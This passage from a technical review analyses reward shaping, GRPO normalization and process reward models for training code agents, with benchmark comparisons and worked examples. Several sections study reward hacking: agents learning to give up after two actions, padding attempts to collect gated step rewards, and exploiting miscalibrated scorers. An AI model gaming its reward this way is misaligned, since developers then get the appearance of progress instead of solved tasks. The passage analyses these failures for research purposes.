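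ALFWorld isn't a coding task, and few developers would reward a code agent for predicting its next observation. But the cancellation doesn't depend on the task. It can occur whenever a developer adds step scores to the reward, normalizes within groups, and trains on issues that the agent usually fails. With a good PRM, the agent might then learn something useful about its failed attempts, but a score that it can exploit would influence training just as strongly.

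### Preserving the objective and preserving the update

The shaping theorem doesn't strictly apply to Wang's reward, because the potential scores the policy's own predictions. We could count the written prediction as part of the state, as we could a code agent's written plan, but the theorem also requires the potential to be zero at the end of the episode, and Wang's potential is not zero there.

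However, these violations can't explain the collapse. Without discounting, the step rewards change an episode's return by at most 0.1 in either direction, while success is worth 10. A policy could therefore earn a higher average return than a more successful one only if their success rates differed by less than 2 percentage points, but the success rate fell by almost 50 points.

The theorem compares expected returns, whereas GRPO computes an update from a small group of attempts. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes that update even when there are no step rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that the expected GRPO update generally differs from the policy gradient of the original objective, the direction in which expected return rises fastest. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) attributes the difference to the division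 alone, since subtracting the mean does not change the objective.

With pass-or-fail rewards, if the agent solves an issue with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). Without dividing by the standard deviation, the issue's influence on the update is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an issue that the agent solves half the time and 0.09 for one that it solves 10% of the time. With the division, the influence is proportional to the square root, so these become 0.5 and 0.3. This raises the harder issue's influence from 36% of the easier one's to 60%. That may well be desirable, but it means that even perfectly potential-based rewards preserve an objective that GRPO does not quite follow.

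Meeting the theorem's conditions wouldn't have prevented the amplification either. Suppose two attempts at an issue fail. In each attempt, the potential starts at zero, rises, and returns to zero when the agent submits. The table shows the six shaping rewards with γ = 1, before and after the code pools and normalizes them.

| | First edit | Second edit | Submit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A, shaping reward | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
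| Attempt B, shaping reward | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Attempt A, normalized | +0.61 | +1.22 | −1.84 | |
| Attempt B, normalized | 0 | +0.61 | −0.61 | |

Both attempts have a total reward of zero, so a version of GRPO that normalizes totals would make no update. But if the code normalizes step rewards and credits each action only with its own reward, training discourages submitting. The zero terminal potential keeps the objective intact, but it also makes submitting look bad here. Dividing all the potentials by 100 would not change the normalized values.

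The developer can avoid this bias by crediting each action with all the shaping rewards from that action onward. As with full credit in the *SWE-MILE* example, the scores then cancel out of the average update, apart from small effects of the normalization. Dividing by a small standard deviation can still add a lot of noise.

Nobody has run this exact comparison, but one of Wang's arms comes close. It replaced the prediction scores with random potentials that varied as much from step to step as the scores did. The agent couldn't influence the potentials, so it had nothing to exploit, and it did not collapse. However, it finished at 23.4%, less than half the baseline. The agent in Devlin and Kudenko's maze coped better with random potentials, but it learned from unnormalized rewards and had plenty of time to explore.

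### Keeping small scores small

Independent experiments support Wang's explanation. In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and deducted up to 0.3 from the reward for long answers, so the shortest wrong answers earned more than other wrong answers. Over four runs, accuracy fell on average from about 72% to 8%, and the answers shrank to a few tokens. When Yu kept the penalty but did not divide by the standard deviation, accuracy stayed at 72% in a single run.

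A code agent could learn to give up in the same way. Suppose a developer deducts 0.001 per action, and four failed attempts last 2, 40, 60 and 100 actions. After normalization, their advantages are about +1.37, +0.30, −0.27 and −1.40. Training then reinforces giving up after two actions nearly as strongly as it would reinforce a success, even though the penalties differ by less than 0.1.

The direction of the step reward also matters. When Yu rewarded longer wrong answers, or wrong answers in the right format, accuracy did not collapse within the 40 training steps. A model can make its wrong answers longer or tidier and still solve problems, but it can't solve them if it cuts its answers to one token. These were single short runs, so they don't establish that such rewards are safe.

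Many training systems discard groups whose attempts all receive the same reward. Yu found that this filter can fail silently. If the software checks the total reward, it keeps groups in which every attempt failed, because step rewards give those attempts different totals. Accuracy fell to 4% with this check, but rose to 75% when the software checked whether the answers were correct. On a widely used training system, changing only this setting raised accuracy from 16% to 76%. These results support filtering groups by the outcome reward alone when step rewards are added.

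Other remedies change how the step score enters the calculation. *SWE-MILE*, for example, does not divide by a standard deviation. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) recommends leaving out the division whenever rewards are graded instead of pass-or-fail, because dividing gives rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Removing the division led to faster improvement in that paper's test.

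A developer can also multiply the outcome reward by the step score rather than add them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) does this to discourage long answers. A failed attempt then earns zero whatever its length, so a group of failures has no reward differences to amplify. With this reward, a code agent would also be unable to learn from partial progress on issues it never solves.

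The evidence is mixed on whether to normalize step scores and outcomes separately. *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that doing so improved accuracy in mathematics and question answering, as part of a method with two other changes. In the ALFWorld study, agents avoided collapse when the prediction reward was normalized separately and its contribution was limited, but they scored 27.9% and 32.1% on the 140 games, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for matching runs without the reward. Separate normalization lets the coefficient affect training again, because the developer applies it after the division. But, as in Liu and colleagues' method, uninformative scores still get the same spread as informative ones, which may be why the results differ.

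In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to repair code that fails to compile, and kept the step scores out of the normalized reward. A patch earns 0.5 if it compiles and another 0.5 if a language model judges it equivalent to the developers' repair. GRPO uses this reward to compute one advantage for the whole attempt, and the step scores determine how it is divided among the steps. If the advantage is positive, three equally long steps with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 get weights of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. If it is negative, the order reverses, so the lowest-scoring steps receive the strongest correction.

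From the same starting checkpoint, training with these weights raised the share of correct repairs from 48% to 53% and cut the average number of steps from 23.5 to 17.0. The theorem doesn't cover this use, because the scores multiply an advantage instead of adding to a reward, and a biased scorer could still strengthen the wrong steps. When all eight attempts at a repair earn the same reward, the scores can't create an update, so the agent isn't misled by them but also learns nothing from those attempts.

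## Training results on software engineering benchmarks

Several teams have trained full code agents with and without extra rewards and counted how many issues each agent resolved. The results show which training methods work better within a given budget. They are much weaker evidence about which policies are optimal, because none of these agents comes close to solving every issue.

### Six ways to train one model

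Cui and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training the open model Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python issues with each of six methods. They tested GRPO, their own SWE-MILE, the rubric model from *SWE-TRACE*, and the gated rewards from Sun, Li and colleagues' *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025). The other two methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, compare attempts that pass through the same state.

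All agents had the same tools and were limited to 200 turns and 256,000 tokens of context. The table shows success rates averaged over four attempts per issue, on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified and the 731 public issues of the harder SWE-bench Pro.

| Method | What it adds to the outcome reward | Verified | Turns | Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
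| GRPO | Only a penalty for badly formatted tool calls | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| Gated rewards | Rewards for tool use if the outcome is good enough | 57.9% | 107.4 | 34.1% | 114.1 |
| GiGPO | A comparison of actions taken in the same state | 58.4% | 93.5 | 34.7% | 91.2 |
| GraphGPO | Credit for moving closer to a successful state | 59.9% | 91.4 | 35.1% | 89.7 |
| SWE-TRACE | A rubric score for the whole attempt | 60.5% | 117.3 | 36.6% | 120.6 |
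| SWE-MILE | Credit for finding files and fixing tests | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

With four attempts at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, the difference between two success rates has a standard error of at most about 1.5 percentage points. SWE-MILE leads GRPO by 5.6 points, which is well above this error, but GRPO, gated rewards and GiGPO differ from one another by much less than 1.5 points.

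This calculation covers only randomness in the evaluation. Training the same agent again can also give a different result, and Cui and colleagues do not report how many times they trained each method. They evaluated a saved version of each agent every five training steps and reported the best one. Choosing the best version raises all the figures somewhat, especially where results fluctuate most. They also wrote their own implementations of the rival methods, which may not be as well tuned as the originals.

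GiGPO and GraphGPO both require identifying when two attempts have reached the same state. Two agents rarely produce identical repositories, so Cui and colleagues counted two states as matching if they passed the same number of fail-to-pass tests and the same number of pass-to-pass tests, and if the agents had found and read the same relevant files. GiGPO then compares the results that followed different actions in matching states. The comparison subtracts an average that depends on the state but not on the action, so in principle it gives a second estimate of the same update, even if the matching is crude.

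GraphGPO merges the attempts into a single graph and credits an action for shortening the path to a successful state. This credit is a difference in potential, where the potential is the negative of the path length, although the graph depends on which attempts the agent made. Both methods had access to the same test results and file records as SWE-MILE but gained much less. Collecting this information is apparently not enough, and how the algorithm turns it into credit also matters.

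### Which parts of SWE-MILE's score help

SWE-MILE differs from GRPO in both its step scores and the way it computes outcome advantages, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of either change. Cui and colleagues also tested SWE-MILE with parts removed one at a time.

| Version | Verified | Turns | Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |
| No navigation potential | 62.0% | 87.3 | 38.0% | 87.8 |
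| No backward credit | 61.4% | 94.4 | 38.3% | 89.2 |
| No verification potential | 60.7% | 96.4 | 35.8% | 95.7 |
| No potentials at all | 59.4% | 115.5 | 34.7% | 115.6 |

The best estimate of what the step scores contribute is the difference between the first and last rows, which is 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro. Most of this seems to come from the tests. Removing the verification potential lowers the score by more than 3 points on each benchmark, while removing the navigation potential lowers it by less than 2, which could be chance. Giving the agent only a command line and a submit command also lowers the score by less than 2 points. This setup makes it harder for the software to detect which files the agent has read.

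Training on outcomes alone lengthened the average attempt from about 80 turns to 115, whereas SWE-MILE's agent stayed close to 80. With γ = 1, the outcome reward is the same for a fix in 40 turns as for one in 140, while SWE-MILE gives a higher score to an action that makes progress now than to one that postpones it. However, when an attempt with a working fix reached the turn or context limit, the outcome-only run gave a flat reward of 0.6 instead of reducing the reward for each turn wasted after the fix. This weaker incentive to stop may explain part of the difference in length.

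Cui and colleagues also varied the weights of the two potentials. As the weights grew, success on both benchmarks rose and then fell, with a sharper fall for the verification weight. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong scores suppress exploration.

The formula suggests that a larger verification weight may also lower performance by changing which solution training favours. In the earlier choice between a patch and a refactor, a weight of 0.2 favours the refactor only if it succeeds at least 79% of the time. Raising the weight to 0.4 increases this threshold to 97%, and at 0.5 training would favour the patch even if the refactor always succeeded. The weight of a true potential-based reward doesn't affect the optimal policies, but a large weight can make learning noisier. A fall in performance alone therefore doesn't show whether the reward changed the optimal policies or made learning noisier.

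For tasks in which the agent writes a whole repository, the team trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. On NL2Repo-Bench, its average score was 33.1 with SWE-MILE, compared with 28.0 with GRPO and 25.7 before training. On the Doc2Repo tasks, the corresponding scores were 54.7, 51.3 and 48.4. There is no sign that the agent learned to exploit SWE-MILE's clipped rewards. The exploits described earlier all take additional turns, but the trained agent took fewer turns than the untrained model on both sets of tasks, averaging 90 compared with 107 on NL2Repo-Bench.

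### Scores for whole attempts

*SWE-TRACE*, the second-best method in the main comparison, trains a PRM that reads every step, but during reinforcement learning the PRM gives each finished attempt a single score s between 0 and 1 instead of rewarding individual steps. For each issue, a language model first writes a rubric that lists the files that should be relevant, the kind of edit to expect and a reasonable number of steps. The PRM learns from pairs of attempts in which either one passed the tests and the other failed, or a judge model chose the better one according to the rubric.

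The reward for an attempt is

R = m[pass] + (1 − m)s

where [pass] is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and m is between 0.5 and 1. Every passing attempt earns more than every failed one. As with TEV's reward, this doesn't guarantee that a policy that passes more often has the higher average. Averaging the formula gives m times the success rate plus (1 − m) times the average rubric score. With m = 0.75, a policy with an average rubric score 0.4 higher can rank first even if its success rate is up to 13 points lower.

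The rubric score distorts the ranking of attempts more than it distorts the optimum. If the environment is deterministic and the agent can solve the issue, the attempt with the highest reward still passes the tests. However, only the passing attempts with the best rubric score remain optimal.

*SWE-TRACE* compares this reward with test results alone, starting from the same fine-tuned models. A 4-billion-parameter model resolved 38.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the rubric score and 36.2% without it. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the rates were 63.5% and 61.1%. The smaller model had resolved 37.8% before reinforcement learning, so training on test results alone lowered its rate by 1.6 points, and training with the rubric raised it by only 1.1 points.

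Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but Cui and colleagues found similar gains over GRPO, 2.3 and 2.7 points on the two benchmarks, with their own implementation and a different judge. They did not reproduce the reduction in length. With the rubric score, the original agents used about 10% fewer tokens per issue, while the replication's agents took slightly more turns than with GRPO.

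*SWE-RM* also scores whole attempts, by estimating the probability s that the issue is resolved. The reward is 1 + s if the tests pass, s if they fail, and s − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with this reward resolved 54.8% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when trained on test results alone. The evaluation used one attempt per issue, so the gain is 15 issues out of 500.

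This reward gives the learned score as much weight as the tests, so a failed patch with a score of 1 earns as much as a correct patch with a score of 0. Whether the reward ranks policies by success rate therefore depends on calibration, meaning how closely the scores match actual success rates. If every attempt finishes and each policy's average score equals its success rate p, the average reward is 2p and the ranking is the same as for success alone. If each policy's average score can be off by up to e, a less successful policy can rank higher only when the success rates differ by less than e. SWE-RM's calibration error was between 0.05 and 0.08 on recorded attempts by three agents. The error could grow during training if the agent finds kinds of attempt that the model scores too highly.

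In one experiment, researchers used two earlier scorers to pick the best of several finished attempts, and both raised the success rate by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. But one scorer had three times the calibration error of the other and was worse at separating successes from failures. Training with that scorer became unstable and eventually collapsed, while training with the other went smoothly.

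In a further test on SWE-bench Multilingual, *SWE-RM* reports that an agent trained on scores from a poorly calibrated model solved 21.0% of tasks, while agents trained only on SWE-RM's scores or only on test results solved about 33%. A scorer that chooses well among finished attempts may therefore be unsuitable as a reward.

### Step rewards behind a gate

Sun and colleagues wanted to reward good tool use without letting these rewards replace the task. Each turn can earn 0.1 for a correctly formatted tool call, and the choice of tool can earn a further reward. The outcome reward has four levels:

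- −2 if the agent never submits
- −1 if it submits without changing the repository
- 0 if its patch fails the tests
- 10 if its patch passes

The agent keeps the step rewards only if the outcome reward reaches a threshold of 0. The paper is inconsistent about a reward of exactly 0, which is what a failed patch earns. The agent keeps the step rewards in that case according to the text, but loses them under the formula.

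To test whether gating preserves the optimum, suppose γ = 1, the limit is 100 turns, every tool call has the right format, and the choice of tool earns no reward. The table gives the returns calculated under these assumptions.

| Attempt | No gate | Gate blocks failed patches | Gate admits failed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patch after 10 turns | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Correct patch after 100 turns | 20 | 20 | 20 |
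| Failed patch after 10 turns | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed patch after 100 turns | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No submission in 100 turns | 8 | −2 | −2 |

Both rules change the set of optimal policies. A quick fix and a padded one are equally good for task success, but the padded one earns 20 and the quick one only 11. If the agent can always solve an issue, the new optimal policy still solves it but takes as many turns as possible.

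The ranking of policies can change too. Under the stricter gate, a policy that takes 100 turns and succeeds 60% of the time has an average return of 12, which is higher than the return of a policy that always succeeds in 10 turns. The looser gate is worse because an agent can earn 10 by padding an attempt and submitting a useless patch, while a policy that takes 10 turns and solves 60% of issues averages only 7. Both gates do prevent an agent from earning a positive return without submitting anything.

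The gate prevented a collapse in submissions during training. Without it, the share of attempts in which the agent submitted fell from 47.6% to 1.4% over 100 training steps. With it, the share rose to 93.8% after 75 steps, then fell to 80.6% after 100.

But the agent solved only 0.2% of SWE-bench Verified, or one issue in 500, before training and at every later check. After 75 steps it changed the repository in only 22.4% of attempts, and at least 71% of attempts ended with an empty submission. Training had mostly taught it to earn a reward of −1 instead of −2, which it could have learned from the outcome rewards without any step rewards. The experiment therefore doesn't show that gated step rewards help, although it does show that ungated ones can do harm.

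Cui and colleagues' comparison is more informative on that point because their model could already solve half the issues. They used SWE-MILE's method of computing outcome advantages for the gated rewards, so the fairest baseline is SWE-MILE without potentials. The gated agent resolved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified and the baseline 59.4%. On SWE-bench Pro, the rates were 34.1% and 34.7%. Gated rewards for tool use produced no measurable improvement.

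### Rewarding progress or changes in progress

Hu and colleagues compared rewarding the change in a progress score with rewarding the score itself. They trained Qwen3.5-9B once with each reward on 264 of TEV's tasks, then evaluated the trained models on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional jobs. Each model attempted every task five times, and the graders gave partial credit.

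| Reward | Mean score | Best score of five | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1 of 18 |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1 of 18 |
| Change in progress, compared by turn | 0.29 | 0.40 | 2 of 18 |
| Change in progress, compared by attempt | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 |
| Progress itself | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1 of 18 |

Both kinds of progress reward raised the mean score from 0.25 to 0.29. Rewarding the change in progress gave the better best-of-five score, but with 18 tasks and one run each, this is weak evidence. The rewards give credit for partial progress, so a higher partial-credit score doesn't necessarily mean the agent finishes more tasks. The share of attempts that fully solved a task rose only from 0.06 to 0.07.

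More attempts ran out of context before the agent submitted when the reward was progress itself than when it was the change in progress. A likely explanation is that each turn earned the current progress score and got no credit for what happened later, so rechecking a nearly complete workspace still earned a high reward, as in the earlier example of an agent that idles in a promising state. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, though, because the version that rewards changes also credits each turn with all later rewards.

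The two middle versions in the table differ only in how the algorithm computes advantages from returns. TEV takes the return from each turn onward and subtracts the group's mean return from that same turn onward across attempts at the task. The alternative subtracts one average for whole attempts, which puts late turns at a disadvantage because less progress remains to be made.

Suppose an attempt reaches a progress score of 0.8 after 19 turns and finishes at 0.9 without passing. With TEV's coefficient of 0.25, its return is 0.225 counted from the first turn and 0.025 counted from turn 20. If the average return for whole attempts is 0.15, subtracting it gives turn 20 an advantage of −0.125, even though the agent made further progress. If the average return from turn 20 is 0.02, subtracting that instead gives +0.005. Neither average depends on the action the agent takes on that turn, so the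 choice between them should mainly affect how noisy the updates are, not which actions they favour on average.

The progress reward also used less computation, at 9.0 GPU-hours per training step compared with 16.7 for the pass-or-fail reward. The software discards any group in which every attempt earns the same reward and samples a new one, and it probably had to do this much more often when the only possible rewards were 0 and 1.

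### What a gain or a tie says about the optimum

If SWE-MILE's gain from step rewards is real, then training on outcomes alone did not reach the best policy the network can represent, because the same network can solve more issues when trained with step rewards.

Faster learning alone could produce the 4.4-point gain, even with a reward that meets all the theorem's conditions, so the gain does not show that the optimal policies changed. SWE-MILE's formula departs from the theorem, but we cannot tell from the gain whether the departures helped or whether the benefits of earlier feedback outweighed the harm they did. A useful additional run would keep SWE-MILE's potentials, set them to zero at the end of each episode and give every action full credit for later changes. Any remaining gain would have to come from less noisy updates.

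A tie also does not show that the optimal policies stayed the same. By the formula above, the gated rewards make padded attempts optimal, yet the agent trained with them had nearly the same success rate as the GRPO agent and took slightly fewer turns on SWE-bench Verified. It had not learned to pad its attempts within the training budget, but a more capable agent, or one trained for longer, might.

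In practice, the reward's ranking of policies matters only for those the network can represent. Developers could check this ranking by measuring the average training reward and success rate of saved versions of several agents. If one agent earns more reward than another but solves fewer issues, the reward misranks policies that training can reach.

All these success rates depend on the tests. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tests as well as exposure during training. OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), the Chinese edition of the announcement, describes an audit of the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark (about 82 issues), had tests that rejected working solutions.

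Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" in its profile of the benchmark. The group runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that it could validate on its own systems.

A model can pass an issue that has faulty tests. Cui and colleagues list a score of 96.0% for Claude Opus 5, so it passes most of these issues. This can happen if the model's fix matches the details that the tests check by chance, or if the original fix was in its training data. The optimal policy for passing these tests may therefore differ from the optimal policy for fixing bugs, even without a step reward.

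These faults are unlikely to explain SWE-MILE's gain, because the step scores added about as much on SWE-bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified.

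## Step scores used to choose actions without training

When a developer uses step scores only at run time, as in SWE-Shepherd, the agent takes whichever of its proposed actions scores highest. The theorem in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives no guarantee for this use, because it covers policies that maximize the whole return, not the immediate score.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, analyzed how shaping affects an agent that looks only H steps ahead. The shaping rewards still add up to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), but the lookahead usually stops before the episode ends, so γᴴΦ(s_H) remains and serves as the agent's estimate of all later rewards. A ranker looks one step ahead (H = 1), so a misleading potential can determine which action it chooses.

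### When the highest score marks the best action

Let Q*(s, a) again be the best expected return after action a in state s. For an agent whose weights stay fixed, this means the best success rate it could reach by choosing well among its own proposals from then on. By the Bellman equation, picking the candidate with the highest Q* in every state is optimal. A score c(s, a) leads to equally good choices if, for any two actions a and b that the agent might propose together,

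Q*(s, a) > Q*(s, b) implies c(s, a) > c(s, b)

The choice of action depends only on the order of the candidates' scores within a state. The scorer can therefore add any function of the state, as in c(s, a) = Q*(s, a) + b(s), because b(s) is the same for every candidate. Ranking by the optimal advantage, which subtracts V*(s), gives the same choices as ranking by Q*. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also derives an ordering condition for training, but that condition applies to the sum of an action's score and all later scores.

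Now suppose the ranker uses the immediate reward plus a potential difference. The expected score is

E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) ] − Φ(s)

If Φ = V*, this is again the optimal advantage, so the action with the highest score is optimal. For learning, *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) proves that updating every state once is enough to find an optimal policy if the potential is V* and the initial values are constant.

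Other potentials can mislead the ranker. Suppose an issue has ten required tests, six of which pass at the start, and Φ is the fraction of required tests that pass, with Φ = 0 after submission. The agent has three actions left and γ = 1. A patch would raise the number of passing tests to nine but leave too few actions for a complete fix. A refactor would lower the number to four, after which one more edit would make all ten pass.

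| Score for the first action | Patch | Refactor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward plus change in Φ | +0.3 | −0.2 | Patch |
| Whole shaped return | −0.6 | +0.4 | Refactor |
| Immediate reward plus change in V* | −1 | 0 | Refactor |

Training would maximize the values in the middle row. There, the refactor is ahead by 1, the same as without shaping, because the later rewards cancel its early loss. The ranker does not use those later rewards. It also has trouble stopping because, once all ten tests pass, submitting scores 0, the same as rereading a file.

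If the potential is close to V* but not exact, small losses can add up over an episode, as they can with AgentPRM's predicted values. The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves along a row of ten squares and uses estimated values in place of some future rewards. A random policy's values guided the agent better than a shortsighted policy's values, even though the random policy earned less from the starting square. The random policy's values rose and fell along the row in the same way as V*.

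### SWE-Shepherd's heuristic scores

The scores in SWE-Shepherd have a different target from Q*. Dihan and Khan collected attempts at the 1,794 SWE-bench tasks outside SWE-bench Verified and labelled each action with the discounted sum of their rule-based scores from that point on. This produced over 15,000 samples, each with the issue, the recent history, an action and a label between 0 and 1. They then trained a language model with an added output layer to predict the labels by minimizing squared error.

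Each label is thus an action value defined by the heuristic reward and the behavior of the agent that made the recording. A model that predicted these labels perfectly would rank actions by how much heuristic reward usually follows them. This ranking may differ from one based on how much each action changes the chance of passing the tests.

Squared error is also an awkward objective for a ranker. Suppose labels have a standard deviation of 0.2 between states and 0.05 between actions in the same state. A model that ignores the action and predicts each state's average would explain 94% of the variance, but it would give every action in a state the same score. This is hard to correct with recorded attempts, because they usually contain only one action from each state.

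Dihan and Khan tested the scorer with GPT-5 mini as the agent, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with at most 30 steps each.

| | Without the scorer | With the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 57% | 51% |
| Average steps | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| Average cost per task | $0.029 | $0.053 |

The scorer shortened the attempts by a fifth but nearly doubled their cost, probably because the agent had to generate several candidates per step.

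The drop of six tasks could easily be chance. If we treat the two results as independent samples, the difference has a standard error of

√(0.57 × 0.43/100 + 0.51 × 0.49/100) ≈ 0.07

so a 95% interval runs from about −20 to +8 percentage points. Both agents attempted the same tasks, which reduces the error by an amount that depends on how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on 20 tasks, the split would be 13 to 7, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 26% of the time. Even with only eight disagreements, split seven to one, the figure would be 7%.

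A single agent's score also varies between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) ran several agents ten times each on all 500 tasks and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between an agent's best and worst runs. A typical standard deviation in their results was 1.5 points, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks, or 4.7 points for the difference between two agents' scores. SWE-Shepherd's result therefore gives no sign that the scorer helps and only weak evidence that it harms.

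The average score was 0.4894 on resolved tasks and 0.4818 on unresolved ones. Dihan and Khan reasonably conclude that their reward correlates only weakly with success, but the comparison doesn't directly test how well the scores rank actions. Adding a function of the state to the scores could widen or reverse the gap between these averages without changing which actions the agent chooses. A better test would take several candidate actions from the same state, let the agent continue many times from each, and check whether the higher-scored actions succeed more often.

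### Scores trained on final success

In *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents*, Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues (2025) trained their scorer to predict whether the attempt would pass the tests. The scorer estimates Q^π, the value of an action if the agent then continues as usual. Picking the highest-scoring action doesn't guarantee an optimal choice, because the agent might usually fail at a refactor that a better policy would complete. But if the estimates are exact, the success rate can't fall because, as with AgentPRM, the best of several proposals is worth at least as much on average as a single random one.

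The scorer was a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 80,000 attempts. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, choosing among four candidates at each step raised the success rate of a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter agent from 22.8% to 32.4%. With GPT-4o as the agent, the rate rose from 22.0% to 29.2%, although the scorer had not trained on any of GPT-4o's attempts. These are averages over ten runs, with standard errors of 0.9 to 1.6 points, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gains. The standard errors don't account for the choice of the 50 tasks. The contrast with SWE-Shepherd fits the ordering condition, but the two scorers also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

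The discount factor γ in the labels affected how actions were ranked. Suppose editing at once leads to success 60% of the time, while reproducing the bug first raises this to 70% but takes two extra actions. At γ = 0.9, reproducing the bug first scores 0.7 × 0.81 ≈ 0.57, below the 0.6 for editing at once. At γ = 0.99, it scores 0.69 and ranks higher. Zainullina and colleagues found that success rose as γ approached 1, and that agents guided with a lower γ tended to skip reproducing the issue and running tests.

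Choosing the highest of several estimates also favours overestimates. If four candidates are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the chosen candidate's score is about 0.10 too high on average. With eight candidates, it is about 0.14 too high. In the experiments, selection raised the scorer's average estimates for attempts that failed, and the benefit of adding candidates levelled off at eight.

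Choosing at more steps can reduce success when the ranker is learned, although it never could with an exact ranker. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) compared selection at every step with selection only where the agent's first proposal scored poorly, using all 500 tasks and two stronger agents.

| Selection method | MiniMax-M2.7 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 72.6% |
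| Every step, scored by the agent's own model | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| Every step, scored by an untrained 4B model | 76.4% | 72.5% |
| Some steps, scored by the same untrained model | 76.9% | 73.6% |
| Some steps, scored by a trained 4B model | 77.2% | 74.3% |

The trained model intervened at fewer than 4% of steps. Its training data are better suited to ranking actions than SWE-Shepherd's because they include several actions from the same state, each with its immediate output and a stronger model's score. The gains are under two points, and the MiniMax baseline varied by 1.4 points, so the order of the rows is uncertain. Scoring every step with the agent's own model shortened attempts by about eight steps for both agents without a measurable gain in success. So shorter attempts, like SWE-Shepherd's, are poor evidence that a scorer ranks actions well.

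Selective scoring also needs more than a correct ranking of candidates within each state. Zou and colleagues compare the first proposal's score with a fixed threshold, such as 0.2, to decide whether to generate alternatives. Adding a function of the state to the scores would keep each state's ranking the same but change which steps fall below the threshold.

### Advice in words

Some models called PRMs give the agent written feedback instead of ranking its actions. SWE-PRM, from the 2025 paper *When Agents Go Astray*, comments on looping, redundant exploration and failure to stop. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds on SWE-PRM's list of errors to train small critics with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every five or ten steps, the critic checks the attempt for 12 kinds of error and adds a few sentences of general guidance to the agent's context. After step 100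 of 150, the agent also gets a reminder to submit soon.

The best trained critic for each agent raised success on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points, without any change to the agents' weights.

| Agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Best trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% |
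| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 37.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 29.4% |

Part of the gain may come from agents finishing more often. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted in only 36% of attempts without a critic, compared with 83% with the best critic. This can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini almost always submitted even without a critic and still gained 10.4 points. The figures somewhat overstate the gains, since Gandhi and colleagues report the better of the two feedback intervals for each combination.

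A ranker can only pick from the actions the agent proposes. If the agent proposes the right action 2% of the time, four independent proposals include it only about 8% of the time, however good the scores are. Advice becomes part of the history and changes the probabilities of all later actions, so it can lead the agent to an action it would otherwise rarely propose.

Advice can also supply the solution. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic, Qwen3-32B's success rate was 40.6% when the critic could suggest specific code and 26.8% when it gave only general guidance. In 23 of 50 sampled tasks with detailed feedback every five steps, the agent copied more than 30% of its final patch from the critic. Gains from advice therefore measure the critic's knowledge of the task and the agent's ability to use it, but they don't test whether a numerical score from the same critic would rank actions correctly.

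### Why a good ranker can be a bad reward

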